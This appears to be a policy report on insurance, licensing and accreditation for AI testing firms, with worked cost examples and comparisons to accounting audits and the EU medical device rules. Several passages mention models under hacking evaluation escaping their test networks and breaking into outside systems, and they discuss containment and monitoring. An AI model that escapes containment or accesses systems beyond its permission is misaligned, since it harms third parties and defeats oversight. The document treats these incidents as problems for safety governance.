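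### What insurers were offering in 2026

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Together they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes models that can create text or code, so it applies to nearly every model a testing firm handles.

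By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file an exclusion without putting it into any policy. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion wording, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it.

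In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion that removes cover for liability from using or developing AI. It applies to several products, including professional indemnity (errors and omissions) policies. A firm that only tests AI models would get very little from a policy with that exclusion.

Cyber insurers have been more cautious about cutting cover. Claims Journal reports that most are clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI, although some executives have discussed exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. According to Life Insurance International, the Financial Times saw draft terms from two large insurers, Beazley and QBE, that would limit payouts for specified AI losses to roughly 10% of a policy's value, or about $500,000 on a $5 million policy. Beazley said the terms were still in development and no active policy contained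 them. QBE said its core cyber policy would still fully cover losses if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident.

Other insurers are selling separate AI policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, relaying The Information, gives limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The higher limits would be enough for the firm in the example, but the terms may not suit it. According to Claims Journal, specialist policies from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL target risks such as underperforming models, false output and intellectual property infringement. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. A testing firm works with unreleased models that may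 change from week to week and that their own developers often cannot explain.

A law that only required testing firms to have liability insurance could therefore leave them with policies that exclude their main risk. To prevent this, the law would have to require cover for a model's unauthorised access to other people's systems, set a minimum limit, and forbid AI exclusions for that harm. Insurers might then refuse to sell the policy or charge more than a small firm could pay, so a government should find out what they would offer before making cover compulsory. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for AI exclusions, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit from more demand for such cover.

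Some insurers are also helping to write the standards they would use to set premiums. In June 2026, Armilla joined the Appia Foundation, a consortium developing specifications for assessing AI systems, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Dawson (2026), writing for Armilla in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, says an underwriter cannot tell from benchmark scores and governance policies how likely a failure is or how much it would cost. The point is fair, though Armilla sells insurance. For a hacking test, an underwriter would want to know how often models leave the environment and how quickly staff stop them. Irregular's estimate of how often its simulations led to incidents is closer to what an underwriter needs than a certificate would be, but someone independent would have to check it.

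### What compulsory cover did for the victims of PIP

French law required makers of medical devices to have liability insurance when PIP was selling its fraudulent breast implants. After PIP went into liquidation in 2010, victims needed its insurer to pay, but the policy covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient sued the insurer, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU treaty's general ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to that limit.

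Other patients sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice decided that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensating patients largely to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

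The notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems could face similar litigation. Article 31 of the EU AI Act normally requires them to carry "appropriate" liability insurance but sets no minimum amount. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so a patient who lost in court would have received nothing from TÜV Rheinland's policy, however large it was.

A testing firm whose model breaks into a company contributes more directly to the harm than a certifier that misses someone else's fraud. The victim may still lose in court if its losses are purely financial. Compulsory insurance would help victims more if the law also gave them a clear right to recover certain costs, such as those of investigating the intrusion and restoring data. The cover would also have to be worldwide, because a model with an open internet connection can reach a company in any country.

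### Should insurers choose and pay the testers?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that developers be required to insure against the harm their models do to others, and that insurers take over verifying that the models are safe. An insurer could hire an outside testing firm, which would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so it would not need to judge the models itself.

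Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it, and they had good reason to want honest tests because they had to pay when faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay UL for testing, but Weil thinks this still works reasonably well because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. A rogue AI model may harm people who never bought anything from its developer, such as the owner of a database it enters, so customers put less pressure on the developer to pay for rigorous tests.

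The proposal would make the testing firm much less dependent on the developer. It might also improve access, since a developer that could not legally operate without cover would find it hard to turn away its insurer's testers. But an insurer would care most about harm that leads to claims, so it might pay for a thorough test of containment and show little interest in worrying model behaviour that no victim could sue over.

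#### Scarce losses and few clients

Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn which faults caused them, but they have relatively little claims data on AI. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND told Reuters that companies are still discovering how autonomous models work and what controls they need. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that an insurer only needs a price at which it will accept the risk. Insurers could sell the cover, as he says, but if they set prices mainly out of caution, careful and careless firms might pay nearly the same, and the insurance would then do little to make anyone safer.

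Insurers would learn slowly from testing firms' claims. Suppose there are 30 firms, each with the 1% annual chance of a serious accident from the earlier example. The chance that all of them go five years without one is 0.99^150, or about 22%. If every firm took the precaution, the chance would be 0.998^150, or about 74%. Five years without a claim would therefore be some evidence that the firms were careful, but not enough for insurers to safely conclude it.

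The market would also be tiny. A firm that takes the precaution would pay a fair premium of 0.2% for $11 million of cover, or $22,000 a year. Thirty such firms would pay $660,000 a year in total, and a single claim for the full limit would use up almost 17 years of their premiums. An inspection that cost the insurer $20,000 would nearly double the price of cover. Shavell's 2005 model leaves out insurers' administrative costs, but here those costs could be high enough that nobody checks the firm's care. One solution would be for an accreditor to inspect each firm once and share the results with every insurer.

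Insurers cope with large claims by covering many policyholders whose accidents are unrelated. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* points out that shared models and infrastructure could produce thousands of claims at once. AI testing is also concentrated, as four large developers used Irregular. A fault in a test harness that many firms shared could affect all of them in the same week. If all 30 firms made a full claim, the insurer would owe $330 million.

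Insuring developers, as Weil proposes, would bring in much larger premiums and so pay for better inspections. But an insurer might have only five frontier developers as clients, and could lose a fifth of that business by demanding a stricter test than its competitors do. Testing firms face similar pressure now. Weil expects the cost of claims to deter insurers from being lenient. This should work for fairly common losses, but an underwriter may have collected several years of bonuses before a rare loss occurs.

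Weil concedes that an insurer could not pay the claims from the worst catastrophes, so it would have no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also suggests that developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do for reactor accidents. These additions improve the proposal, but they mean the government would still need people who understand the models.

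### Protecting testers who act in good faith

Testers also need protection from some lawsuits. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may have broken the developer's terms of use, and the developer could threaten to sue even though the work is useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith safety research and auditing only if the tester follows established best practices. They also want these protections to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody has to pay for harm.

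A safe harbour can coexist with compulsory insurance if the law separates the developer's claims from those of outsiders. A developer that agrees to a test could give up its right to sue over the attack on its own model. The owner of another company's database did not agree to the test and should keep the right to sue, so that the testing firm's insurance can cover the claim. If the safe harbour blocked the owner's claim as well, the insurer would have nothing to pay, and careful firms would lose the reward of a lower premium.

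The conditions for the safe harbour also need care, because Weil warns that a legal shield encourages companies to do only what earns it, rather than what best reduces risk. A firm might complete every item on an approved containment checklist and ignore a new danger that its engineers had noticed. This matters less if the shield covers only claims by the developer, because the firm would still be liable to third parties harmed by that danger.

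A student who tests a public chatbot's safeguards from a laptop should get legal protection without having to buy insurance, because the test is unlikely to harm an outsider. The case for compulsory insurance is much stronger when a firm gives a model hacking tools and removes its safeguards.

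## Should testing firms need a licence, and what would that do to small ones?

Compulsory insurance does little for safety if insurers cannot see how careful a testing firm is. A licensing authority could look for itself before a firm started work. The case for licensing AI testing firms has four premises:

1. People who buy a test or rely on its results cannot judge its quality.
2. Outsiders bear part of the harm when a test goes wrong.
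3. Contracts between developers and testing firms do not protect those outsiders.
4. An authority could tell good testing firms from bad ones.

If the fourth premise is false, a licence requirement would exclude firms without making tests more accurate or safer, even if the other three premises are true.

### Who can judge a test?

Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that people's LinkedIn profiles can sound amazing without showing whether they have ever done this kind of work. A Fortune 100 company that needs an evaluation therefore calls one of the few firms it recognises, which puts good but little-known firms at a disadvantage. British buyers have similar trouble. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said the quality of services on the market was unclear. Some certificates of competence existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the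 national accreditation service.

But the main buyers of hacking tests are frontier developers, which employ some of the people best able to judge the tests. Unlike a surgeon's patient, Anthropic's staff can check the work, by reading a testing firm's transcripts and rerunning its tasks. So the first premise is doubtful for developers. It is much stronger for governments, customers and the public, who often see only a summary. They also can't count on the developer to demand a good test, since a weak test that finds nothing may suit the developer better.

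These readers mainly need information about the firm. Accreditation could supply that without stopping anyone from working, so the first premise alone doesn't justify a licence.

### Harm to outsiders

The accidents of 2026 showed that a test can harm people who never agreed to it, but most AI tests can't. A firm that scores a chatbot's answers to medical questions may get the score wrong, but the chatbot will not break into a hospital's computers. The risk to outsiders therefore supports restricting certain tests rather than the whole trade.

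It also applies to tests that developers run themselves. The intrusion at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's in-house test, which a licence for outside firms would not have covered. Such a licence could make things worse, because a developer that didn't want to wait for a licensed firm could run the dangerous test itself.

The third premise is true as the law stands, since an outsider usually can't enforce a contract between two other companies. But a contract can still protect outsiders. If a developer insists on a closed network and checks it, a stranger's database is safer even if the stranger can't sue. Developers have good reasons to insist, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Anthropic now asks its evaluators for this kind of protection, but it started only after its models had broken into real systems, and another developer might ask for less. A law could require everyone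 to take these precautions, which would deal with much of the problem without a licence.

### Could an authority tell good firms from bad?

An authority needs a defensible reason to refuse a licence, and AI testing has few agreed standards on which to base one. The UK government worried that certifying a testing process might imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods as the science improves.

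The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405, even though the bill set only minimum standards for auditors and did not require them to pass a competence test before registering. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a state senate hearing, reports that the Chamber's Laura Bennett called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also opposed the bill, writing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and sufficient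 resources.

Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, so delay suits them. They still have a point, because clients may mistake registration for approval even if the state prints a disclaimer. But waiting also delays the benefits of a register that publishes auditors' procedures, which gives standards writers something to compare and clients a list of firms to contact. The Chamber's argument is stronger against a licence, because a licensing authority has to turn some firms away, while a register accepts everyone who files the form.

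The argument is very weak against rules on containment. Even without knowing how to measure a model's hacking ability, an authority can check whether a test network connects to the internet, whether a firm keeps logs, and whether anyone responds to alarms. The fourth premise is therefore fairly secure for containment but weak for the quality of measurement.

### Would a lighter rule do?

The table compares a licence with three lighter measures.

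| Measure | Effect on poor measurement | Effect on dangerous tests |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Readers can look up a firm's methods and funding | After an accident, officials know whom to contact |
| Voluntary accreditation | Readers can look for a firm that assessors have examined | None on firms that do not apply |
| Security rule for dangerous tests | None | Bans an open connection, but nobody may notice a violation |
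| Licence for dangerous tests only | None | An inspector examines the environment before the first test |
| Licence for all testing firms | Keeps out firms that the authority considers incompetent | An inspector examines the environment, if the licence covers containment |

Voluntary accreditation would protect against poor measurement nearly as well as a licence. It works only if someone checks for the accreditation mark, but a government could refuse to rely on reports without it. A firm wrongly refused accreditation can still work and may prove the accreditor mistaken, while a firm wrongly refused a licence does not have that chance.

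For dangerous tests, the choice is between a security rule and a licence. A rule with penalties might not be enough, because victims may not notice an intrusion and a five-person firm may not have the money to pay for it. The open connection in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for seven months. A licence that required an inspection before the first test would at least give someone outside the firm a chance to find such a fault.

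The licence would add one outside check and the power to stop a careless firm. The security rule would still have to cover every later run. A licence is worth requiring for any test that could harm strangers, and the requirement should apply to anyone who runs such a test, including developers and public institutes.

### What the main proposals would license

#### Tiered accreditation and an oversight board

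Brundage and colleagues would start by accrediting individual auditors. The lowest tier of their programme would certify basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in fields such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and good quality management. People without a credential could still do limited jobs on an audit, such as technical analysis. Graduate students and professors could train for audit work alongside their research. Governments might accept only accredited organisations for some purposes, such as public procurement.

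The oversight board would set baseline standards and could revoke accreditation, fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. It might check the quality of an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove board members, and that many members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They expect setting up the board to take time because it needs legislation. In the meantime, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on the quality and supply of audits.

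Endorsements by specialty would suit small firms, since a biosecurity firm could seek one endorsement instead of proving that it can assess every area. But an endorsement would certify what an auditor can assess, not whether it tests safely. An expert in cybersecurity may still leave a test network unsecured, so the board would have to add containment rules for auditors that run dangerous tests.

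#### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose giving private firms much more power, an idea they had already set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, which the system would regulate. A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and later switch. The regulator could write rules for the company, monitor it and fine it. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

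Hadfield and Clark give the example of a government that wants to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It first announces when it will license red-teaming firms, and the date by which every frontier developer must hire one. An expert group then decides whether an applicant's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. At first the group relies on its own judgement. As it learns from re-examining the licensed firms, it adds more specific requirements or numerical measures.

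They expect the guaranteed demand to attract investment in better tests. The government would also have fewer organisations to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But they concede that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI, which is close to the situation with frontier models.

The system depends on outcomes that a government can measure. If a regulator of self-driving cars does its job badly, accident figures should eventually show it. No such figures exist for biological attacks carried out with a model's help, and waiting for attacks to count would be disastrous. The expert group would have to judge the testing methods directly and, as with any other licence, there are too few standards to judge them against.

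#### Fathom's licensed verifiers and Scholl's criticism

Fathom proposes a similar system that developers could choose to join. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, summarises and criticises it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations. Developers that opted in would need certification from one of these organisations, and would get partial protection from certain lawsuits in return. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of California's SB 813 similarly offered developers of certified models a presumption that they were not liable. The enacted law gives developers much less protection.

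Supporters like the mix of public goals and private expertise. Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, praised SB 813 and AB 1405 as a flexible, market-based approach in which the state sets outcomes and qualified experts verify them.

Scholl expects competition between verifiers to work against safety. A verifier that did more than the government's minimum would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so developers would go elsewhere. Verifiers would do better to meet the minimum and compete on speed and cost. He points out that before 2008 a strict credit-rating agency would have lost clients immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

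Hadfield and Clark accept some of this. They want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, and rely on the licence to guarantee quality. They also treat the rating agencies and the American aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, and say their system would fail if governments did not supervise the private regulators properly. They disagree with Scholl about whether a government can set and enforce a good enough minimum standard.

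It probably can for containment. If a verifier finds a cheaper way to prove that a network is closed, everyone benefits. Scholl is more convincing about tests of dangerous abilities. A lazy tester and a thorough one can both report that a model is safe, and the government may not learn for years whether they were right. Until it has a better way to check, competition on price is likely to favour lazy testers.

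#### The British roadmap

The UK government considered three ways to improve AI assurance, the wider work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes firms use, or accredit the firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was not yet mature enough for the other two. A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires, and later develop a certification or registration scheme. The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. The consortium now exists, and BCS, a professional body for computing, leads its work on professional standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

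This plan is reasonable for a market of more than 524 companies, many of which do only low-risk work such as checking documents or chatbots. It is less useful for hacking tests, because a code of ethics and a list of skills take time to produce, and a qualified engineer can still forget to close a connection. The government could adopt a security rule for dangerous tests now and let the profession develop at its own pace.

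#### Testing by public institutes

A government could also do the most sensitive tests itself, as Britain does through UK AISI. A public institute needs no fee from the developer, and it doesn't go out of business if a developer dislikes its report. But unless the law guarantees access, the institute may still depend on the developer to grant it.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can keep up, arguing that public bodies struggle to recruit top engineers and lack the incentives to invent new testing tools. UK AISI is some evidence against this, since it runs advanced hacking tests and has published its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. But one institute can't do everything, and the UK government says UK AISI concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI. The institute's accident in July 2026 also showed that a public body can run a dangerous test badly, so public bodies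 should need the same outside check as private firms.

### What happened to small auditors after Sarbanes-Oxley?

Licensing is likely to drive some firms out of the market, and whether that is good or bad depends on which ones leave. The best evidence comes from American accounting. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made them register and accept inspections.

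The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer reviews or broken the new regulator's rules, and reviewers and inspectors found more serious problems at them. Their former clients then got stricter auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had improved auditing by giving weak firms a reason to leave.

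Later research makes this less certain. In *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, Fargher, Jiang and Yu compared the auditors that left with the small firms that took over their clients. They looked at how often clients had to correct their published accounts and how much of clients' reported profits depended on managers' discretion. They did not find that the departing firms were worse on these measures.

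The two studies measured different things. Skipping a peer review may indicate bad auditing, but it may also mean that a small firm could not spare the time or money. Corrected accounts are closer to what investors care about, but they are rare and some errors never come to light. Together, the studies suggest that the firms that left were worse at following rules, but do not settle whether their audits were less accurate.

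The departures also did not solve the problem of poor audits. CFO's *Small Auditors Pose Misstatement Risks* (2013) reports that the regulator inspected small American audit firms between 2007 and 2010 and found at least one significant deficiency at 44% of them. The regulator found fewer deficiencies than in its previous report but still considered the number unacceptable.

AI testing could not absorb losses on this scale. Clients of the departing accountants could find another auditor trained in the same standards, but the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. If the only firm with a good test for a particular biological risk closed, the test might disappear with it.

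If testing firms needed a licence, larger companies might take over the work. When UKAS ran a pilot to accredit certifiers of AI management systems, the first group included established firms such as TUV UK, and many of the next 12 applicants operated worldwide. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, also raises the question of whether start-ups would thrive as private regulators, AI companies would buy them, or existing institutions would divide the market among themselves. A certifier of management systems can't simply start running hacking tests, so if licensing favoured big firms, some of the most useful skills could be lost.

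### How a shortage of certifiers develops

The EU's 2017 medical device rules show what can happen when a strict entry requirement takes effect before enough firms have met it. Certifiers needed a new designation under those rules, and *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), by the certifiers' own association, Team-NB, shows that they were slow to get it.

| Year | Designated certifiers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 |
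| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 36 |
| 2023 | 42 |
| 2024 | 50 |

Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reports that in November 2022, more than 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by the end of 2024, and pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. According to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications by February 2025, and certifiers had issued 12,177 certificates. Certifiers had rejected only 650 applications, so the low number of certificates was mostly due to slow progress rather than unsafe products.

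The certifiers were only part of the cause, since an application spent an average of 58% of its time with the manufacturer, according to Instituto Pedro Nunes' *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Still, 60% of certifiers took 13 to 18 months to assess a product and its maker's quality system, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. A study for the European Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product range to cope with the rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

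A licensing authority for AI testing firms could create a similar queue. If 36 firms applied on the first day and the authority could assess one a month, the last would wait three years. Developers would keep releasing models in the meantime. They would probably hire whichever firms already had a licence, or tell the government that no qualified tester was available, as the EU's Code of Practice already allows. The authority should therefore assess firms before the ban on unlicensed work begins, and postpone the ban if too few have been assessed.

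### Ways to limit the burden

Exempting small firms that run dangerous tests would be a mistake, even though an exemption is the simplest way to protect them. A model that escapes from a five-person firm can do as much damage as one that escapes from a company with 5,000 staff. An exemption would also give firms a reason to stay small, and developers a reason to send their riskiest tests to the firms with the fewest duties. In accounting, where how often a firm is inspected depends on how many listed clients it has, *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found better audits at firms that were inspected more often.

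Scaling duties to the danger of the test avoids this problem and frees most small firms from the expensive duties, since most tests are harmless to outsiders. The difficulty is deciding which tests are dangerous enough to require those duties. A rule that named particular tests would soon be out of date, so it should be based on what the model could do if containment failed, which depends on its tools, its remaining safeguards and the networks it could reach.

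Shared test environments could help the firms that still face strict duties. A small firm could bring its tasks to a secure environment that a public institute or a specialised company maintains, instead of building its own. In 2024, NTIA made the related argument that researchers should have more access to computing power, and relayed calls for publicly supported testbeds and data. The UK government says that UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried out secure enclaves for evaluations. But a fault in a shared environment would affect every firm that used it, as Irregular's open connection affected several developers. There should be more than one shared environment, and each firm should check the connection before its runs.

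Provisional status would let a new firm earn money while it waits for a full inspection. It could test public models, or design hacking tasks for a licensed organisation to run. The limited roles that Brundage and colleagues propose for people without credentials would serve the same purpose. The authority should set itself a deadline for deciding, because a firm could otherwise spend several years on reduced work.

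Reducing application fees is easy but solves only a small part of the problem, because staff still spend months on documents. The UK government cites a survey of companies that had considered certifying cybersecurity products and processes under an international scheme. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost. Paying for inspections through a levy on developers and giving small firms free templates and advice would help more.

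It makes sense to exempt unpaid research from registration and accreditation, because a student who tests a public chatbot should not need the state's permission. Containment rules should still apply, because an escaped model does the same damage whether or not anyone paid for the test. A university that wants to run a model with hacking tools and no safeguards should follow the same containment rules as a company.

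Strict duties may also lead good firms to avoid dangerous tests. Fathom reports that open-ended liability already discourages evaluators from entering the market. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors with little capital might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. A licence would be more attractive if it protected firms from lawsuits by the developer, as long as outsiders could still sue.

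### Two five-person firms under one scheme

Under a hypothetical law, every commercial testing firm must register, and any test that gives a model hacking tools and removes its safeguards requires a licence. Two firms open under this law, each with five staff.

The first firm tests public chatbots for bias. It sends a chatbot 10,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compares the scores. The second firm measures the hacking ability of unreleased models, with their safeguards off, in simulated company networks.

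| Duty | Bias firm | Hacking firm |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Yes | Yes |
| Get permission before starting | No | Yes, after an inspector has tried to get out of the test environment |
| Check before each run | No legal duty | Test the network, check invented names and list the permitted targets |
| Monitor runs | No legal duty | Stop automatically on any outside connection and alert someone on call |
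| Keep records | Prompts, answers and scoring rules | The same, plus full transcripts and network logs |
| Report problems | Tell clients about wrong results | Also warn affected outsiders within 24 hours |
| Carry insurance | No | Yes, for a model's unauthorised access to other systems |
| Get accredited | Optional | Optional |

The bias firm could register in a day and start work the next. A licence would delay it without protecting anybody's computers. The firm could still publish a misleading result, for example by using names that differ in social class as well as ethnicity. Without an agreed standard for bias tests, a licensing official might not catch this, but another researcher could if the firm published its prompts.

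The hacking firm has much more to do. Monitoring is the hardest part, because keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week. That is 4.2 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, or nearly the firm's whole staff. An automatic shutdown is more realistic. The firm would still need someone on call, but that person could sleep unless the alarm went off.

Suppose the firm has revenue of $1.5 million a year. It hires a security engineer for $200,000, and pays $20,000 for an inspection and $22,000 for insurance. These costs total $242,000, or about 16% of its revenue, and absorbing them could easily put it out of business. If it passed them on to four frontier developers, each would pay about $60,000, which they could easily afford. A non-profit that charges no fees would instead need money from donors or from a levy on developers.

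The firm could also rent a shared environment. The host would close the network, monitor the connections and hold the licence for the environment. The firm would remain responsible for its tasks and prompts, including the list of permitted targets. It might need only a part-time security adviser, though it would have less freedom to design unusual networks. It could start working this way while it waited for its own licence.

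Each firm's duties would depend on the tests it runs, not on what it calls itself. If the bias firm began testing an AI agent that applies for jobs on real websites, it would need rules about which sites the agent could use and what it could submit, but it still wouldn't need a hacking licence. If the hacking firm spent a month asking a public chatbot multiple-choice questions about computer security, it could do so under the same light duties as the bias firm.
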